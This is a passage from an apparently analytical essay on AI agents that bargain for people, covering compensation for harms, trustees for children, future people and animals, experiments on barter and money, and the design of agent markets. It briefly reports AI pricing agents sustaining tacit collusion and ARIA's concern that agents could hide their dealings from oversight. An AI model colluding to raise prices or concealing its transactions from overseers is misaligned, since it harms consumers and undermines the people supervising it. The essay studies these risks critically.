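Finally, someone has to detect the harm and trace it to its source. Suppose the factory across the river emits an odourless fume instead of noise, which costs the household there 160 a week, and the law entitles the household to full compensation. Before compensation, the owner and his first neighbour together gain 150 a week by moving the shift and 60 by stopping it. If they had to pay the 160, they would stop the shift. But if the household had only an even chance of finding the source, the owner and neighbour would expect to pay 80. They would then move the shift, because doing so would still gain them 70. A court could correct for this by doubling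 the compensation, if it knew how often victims fail to find the source.

Tacit collusion is especially hard to detect. Tran and Yu had to copy the market and interfere with one of the agents because they could not tell from prices alone whether anyone was enforcing a cartel. An outside investigator would need access to the sellers' software. It may also be unclear which firms to penalise. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents did most to keep prices high, but Claude and DeepSeek agents priced slightly below them and earned more. A rule that penalised only the firm that led prices up would miss the firms that profited most.

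### Those who cannot choose an agent

Some of those affected could never appoint an agent, however cheap agents became. Someone else has to appoint one for them and decide what it should ask for.

Parents usually act for their children, but they may also be parties to the deal. If the family in Krier's delivery example sells its consent, the parents receive the money and the child with asthma breathes the fumes. Most parents would put the child first, but parents behind on rent might accept a price that a separate guardian would refuse.

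Future people cannot state a price, so a trustee would have to choose one for them, and the trustee's discount rate, which looks like a technical assumption, can determine whether a deal goes ahead. Suppose two firms would gain £200,000 today from a deal that does £1 million of damage in a hundred years. A trustee who discounts the future at 3 percent a year values that damage at about £52,000 and could accept £100,000 for it. At 1 percent, the trustee values the damage at about £370,000, which is more than the firms would gain, so no price would satisfy both sides. The payment would also have to go into a fund that nobody diverts to other uses for a century.

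Animals cannot use money, so their representative would have to ask for something they can use, such as habitat or a quiet breeding season. It would also have to judge how much a disturbance matters to them, and choose between species when the same hedge shelters both owls and the mice they eat.

Competition between agents cannot protect a child, an unborn person or an owl, because none of them can switch to a better agent. If the firms that want a deal could pick the trustee, they would pick one who asks for little. The power to appoint and dismiss the trustee must therefore belong to someone who gains nothing from the deal.

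## Whether efficient bargaining needs rules set from above

Agents that bargain for people need institutions for finding each other, making payments and tracking debts. Krier expects many of these institutions to grow out of the agents' own dealings, as people form clubs and choose between services. Other researchers want someone to design them before agent markets become large. The two positions overlap because designed rules can be voluntary. A company can design a marketplace that nobody has to use, whereas a law also binds people who never agreed to it.

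### Barter, credit and money

Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could organise trade without such institutions. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. Small groups managed well by bartering, but groups of 8 to 12 completed fewer than half of their trades.

Barter is hard because two people can swap directly only if each has what the other wants. Suppose Ann has apples and wants a chicken, Ben has a chicken and wants a toothbrush, and Carol has a toothbrush and wants apples. No single swap satisfies both sides. Ann has to accept Carol's toothbrush, which she doesn't want, and then trade it to Ben for the chicken.

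Larger groups need longer chains. If each good has exactly one taker, chosen at random, then on average only about one agent can get the good it wants through a direct swap, whether the group has 8 members or 12. If all 12 belong to a single chain, they need at least 11 swaps, and in at least five of these, an agent accepts a good only to pass it on. The agents also have to find those swaps among 66 possible pairs, compared with three in Ann's group.

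A central planner improved the results only slightly. Imas and Krishnan then let the agents give each other IOUs, which led to a few trades but never worked reliably. An IOU can become money if people accept it as payment because they expect others to accept it too. The agents' conversations showed that they understood this, but they never used IOUs that way. When Imas and Krishnan gave them money and an exchange where they could post bids and offers, every trade succeeded, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

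In this very simple economy, each agent wanted one thing and trade was frictionless. Imas and Krishnan describe the agents as state of the art but do not say which models they used, so it is hard to judge how newer ones would do. In the run with eight agents, prices never changed. Money helped because Ann could sell to one agent and buy from another, not because prices reflected scarcity. In a dispute over noise, finding the right price is usually harder than finding someone to trade with.

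### Rules that replace money or skill

The planner's poor results are weak evidence against planning, since a short program could have solved the same problem without using money. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes one, David Gale's top trading cycles. Everyone points to the owner of the thing they want most. When the pointing forms a loop, each person in it gets the thing they wanted and leaves, and the others point again. If Ann points to Ben, Ben to Carol and Carol to Ann, all three get what they want in one step. The procedure is efficient and voluntary, and no one can gain by lying about what they want. Kidney exchanges use the same logic for patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them.

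So the agents needed a rule, but they did not necessarily need prices. Top trading cycles would still not settle most disputes between neighbours, because the factory owner wants money rather than something the neighbour already has.

A good enough record of past exchanges could also replace money. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof of this by the economist Narayana Kocherlakota and argues that the institutions available to a group depend on what its members can do. If every agent could check who had given what to whom, Ben could give Ann his chicken because the record showed that she had given apples to Carol. AI agents might keep such records more easily than people do, but someone would have to stop them from abandoning their debts and returning under new names.

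Money has also emerged in simpler simulations without anyone designing it. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes a 1990 project that gave programs arbitrary rules of thumb, which they adapted by keeping track of what had worked. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) compares five groups of models of money and lists emergence as a feature of all five. Language models might settle on a currency if they learned from enough trading, so one failed experiment with IOUs does not prove that they need someone to design one.

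There is stronger evidence that good rules can make up for poor traders. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had programs bid at random in an auction with many buyers and sellers, and barred them only from trades that would lose money. These programs captured nearly as much of the possible gain as human traders, while programs that bid at random without that restriction did not. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) notes there is no reason to assume language models will match human results in such auctions.

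One reason for doubt is that agents built on the same model may make the same error, whereas random errors tend to cancel. Hadfield and Koh warn that prices could then stop reflecting what people want. If most agents in a city undervalued quiet by a fifth, the price of quiet would fall, and no household could tell from the market that the price was wrong.

Markets can also coordinate AI agents that serve only their team. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, describes groups of 10 to 17 agents that bid virtual money for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. With practice, a group built on Llama 3.1 raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 15.9 to 57 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for a single agent. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the design, such as the auction. The agents followed rules written by people, although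 no central controller assigned their roles. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) also found that auctions allocated tasks better than a language model instructed to assign them, at similar cost.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) explains that agents in these systems go bankrupt and disappear if they bid more than their work earns, which pushes bids towards the true value of the work. A town would lack this advantage because it cannot remove households whose agents run out of money.

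### Boundaries around agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues expect an agent economy to arise whether or not anyone plans it, and worry most about how it will connect to the human economy. They call the boundary between the two permeable if trouble on one side spreads easily to the other. As a warning, they cite the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. Agents that negotiate faster than people can follow might spread an error just as quickly.

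Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate currency and supervising its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose each household's agent could convert no more than 50 a week. A faulty agent could then lose only 50 before a person checked the account, but the neighbour in the factory dispute could not pay the 130 needed to stop the noise. Noise and fumes also affect people directly, so a market in them can never be fully isolated. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely isolated agent economy would be useless.

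Nobody can create such a boundary alone, because people could trade somewhere else. The same applies to auctions that give everyone an equal allowance of credits. A rich household that can outbid its neighbours with money has little reason to join, so someone would have to rule that certain resources can be bought only with credits. People could also register many agents to collect many allowances. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, such as an iris scan or vouching by people the system has already verified.

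They also propose markets that pay agents for progress on public goals, such as reducing plastic pollution. They report critics' concerns that governments setting such "missions" may choose goals that are too simple, favour particular industries, and overlook damage to other goals. A city that paid agents to keep lorries out of the centre might get cleaner air there and dirtier air in the suburbs. Paying for results instead of particular solutions would reduce favouritism, but agents might find ways to collect the reward without achieving the result.

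Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing these ideas in small trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity or dividing water among farms in one district. Automated monitors would flag suspicious transactions, a second automated layer could freeze them while it gathered evidence, and people would judge the hardest cases.

### Rules about which agents people use

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening before the bargaining starts, when people choose their agents. A mediator, such as the platform that hosts the negotiation, could ban some choices, subsidise others or recommend a combination of choices.

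In one of their examples, two parties negotiate a contract, and each chooses an expensive or a cheap model as its agent. The second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the bargaining more efficient but gives that party a larger share of the gains. The table shows each party's payoff after paying for its agent.

| Rule | Choices | First party | Second party | Total |
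|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | both cheap, with tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Tool banned | both cheap | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Expensive models required, tool banned | both expensive | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

A mediator who wanted the largest total would only ban the tool, but this would make the second party slightly worse off. The two could reach the same outcome voluntarily if the first paid the second 0.10 to give up the tool, since both would then gain. The first party would need proof that the second had actually given it up. Better verification could therefore replace some of the rules a mediator would otherwise impose.

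Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data on how 13 older language models bargained with each other. If each side chose the model that served it best, given the other's choice, one side used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11 percent. Recommending a pair of models, and giving users vouchers if both sides followed the recommendation, raised it by about 30 percent. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original payoff.

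The restriction worked only because the mediator also excluded one outdated Gemini model. If that model had been available, both sides might have chosen it and done worse than with no rule. A mediator therefore has to know a good deal about the agents and keep up as they change. The mediator may also have its own interest in a restriction. For example, a platform that sells Gemini models would profit from requiring them. Madmon and Tennenholtz recommend that mediators explain their decisions, and suggest requiring that an intervention leave nobody worse off. The ban in the table would fail that test unless the second party received compensation.

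### Where each design puts the cost

No design can get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Irene Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* traces decades of changes to financial markets and concludes that such impossibility results persist and "only their cost moves". A designer can only choose what form the cost takes and who bears it.

Stock exchanges that process each order as it arrives reward whoever is fastest, so trading firms spend heavily on speed just to keep up with each other. Holding auctions at short intervals instead removes that advantage, but no new price can form between auctions. When Taiwan's exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices became more accurate. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller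 companies lost more.

Some blockchains also process trades in batches, but they let one participant choose the order within each batch, and that participant can profit by trading ahead of everyone else. Agent markets could have the same weakness. Aldridge points out that there are now standards for how agents connect to tools, pay and identify themselves, but none for deciding who gets something that many agents want. If twenty delivery firms want the last permit for a quiet street, whoever runs the queue can charge for a place at the front.

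Under Aldridge's own proposal for allocating scarce goods, each agent reports a few preferences instead of a complete ranking. A quick test then shows when no fixed allocation can leave every agent better off than a random draw, which happened in 78 of 100 simulated markets. The test doesn't prevent the loss, but it lets people learn about it before they take part.

Designers can also have a financial interest in their recommendations. In Aldridge's model, markets that hide orders until a trade is complete rank above both public exchanges and periodic auctions. Aldridge discloses an affiliation with AbleBlox, which develops such a market. The ranking may well be right, but a regulator should ask someone else to check it.

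### Voluntary institutions and a lean state

Krier wants the state to become a "framework guarantor" that protects property, contracts and basic rights while people choose their other institutions. An institution that has to attract members has a reason to serve them well. Imas and Krishnan's exchange fits this model because traders would gain by joining it, nobody outside it would lose, and a private company could run it.

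Letting people choose whether to join works less well when someone gains by staying out, as the owner of land that a project needs does, or when a deal harms people who never joined. Krier suggests taxing owners on the prices they declare for their own property and making people who veto a project pay compensation, but these remedies would have to be compulsory to stop owners from holding out. His state would therefore do more than enforce contracts, at least in disputes over land.

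A voluntary marketplace can also become hard to leave. If every delivery firm negotiates on one platform, a resident who quits it loses the chance to be compensated for putting up with fumes. ARIA warns that agents may have to deal through shared platforms that control identity, rules and fees. Its Scaling Trust programme uses public money to fund open tools that would let agents find each other, negotiate their own terms and verify promises directly. An agent would work out what its user needs, agree on terms with the others, build a secure way to carry them out and report back with evidence.

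The tools would need rules of their own. ARIA's list of new abilities that agents might use includes hiding the true nature of their dealings from oversight. This could protect a user's privacy, but it could also help a cartel avoid detection.

Krier may also be only partly right that societies turned to central rules because bargaining was too expensive. *Williamson and Coase* examined American laws on air pollution, fishing and endangered species, and found no empirical support for the common claim that Coasean bargaining costs more than prescriptive regulation. *Where's Coase* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) adds that Coase's approach has not been primary in any American environmental law, and points to political deal-making and the pursuit of special advantages. This supports Krier's fear that special interests capture the rules. But if lawmakers prefer detailed rules for political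 reasons, they may keep them even after agents make bargaining cheap.

### What rule-makers know and whom they answer to

Rules that depend on precise knowledge are easy to get wrong. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that researchers began to treat simplicity and robustness as requirements after finding that finely tuned procedures were fragile. This favours rules such as a posted fee for driving down a street, which a council can set without knowing how every household feels about fumes.

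Designers can also test a rule before using it. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which governments could check for unintended effects and see who gains or loses. Such a simulation might expose a loophole that delivery firms would exploit. It is less likely to reveal how much residents value quiet, because its designers have to supply or estimate those values. Small trials with real households would be more informative but slower.

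Even a well-informed designer needs authority to impose a rule. Tomašev and colleagues would proceed only with the support of everyone who has a stake. Taken literally, this requirement gives every stakeholder a veto, so a company that profits from the existing system could block a new rule until it got a better deal. A majority vote avoids that problem, but it lets the majority put the burden on a minority, as when residents of nineteen streets vote to send all the lorries down a twentieth.

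AI agents might eventually write the rules too. Chloe Su, one of the researchers in John's account, wants agents to judge which of their market's rules help and to propose better ones. When a team is solving mathematics problems, people can check whether a new rule produces more correct answers. But a rule for a neighbourhood might raise total gains while moving the fumes to the poorest street, and no score can settle whether that is an improvement. The council could let agents draft such a rule but require a vote that includes residents of that street, with extra protection if they are outnumbered. It could also give the rule an end date, so the firms profiting from it would have to persuade the residents again.
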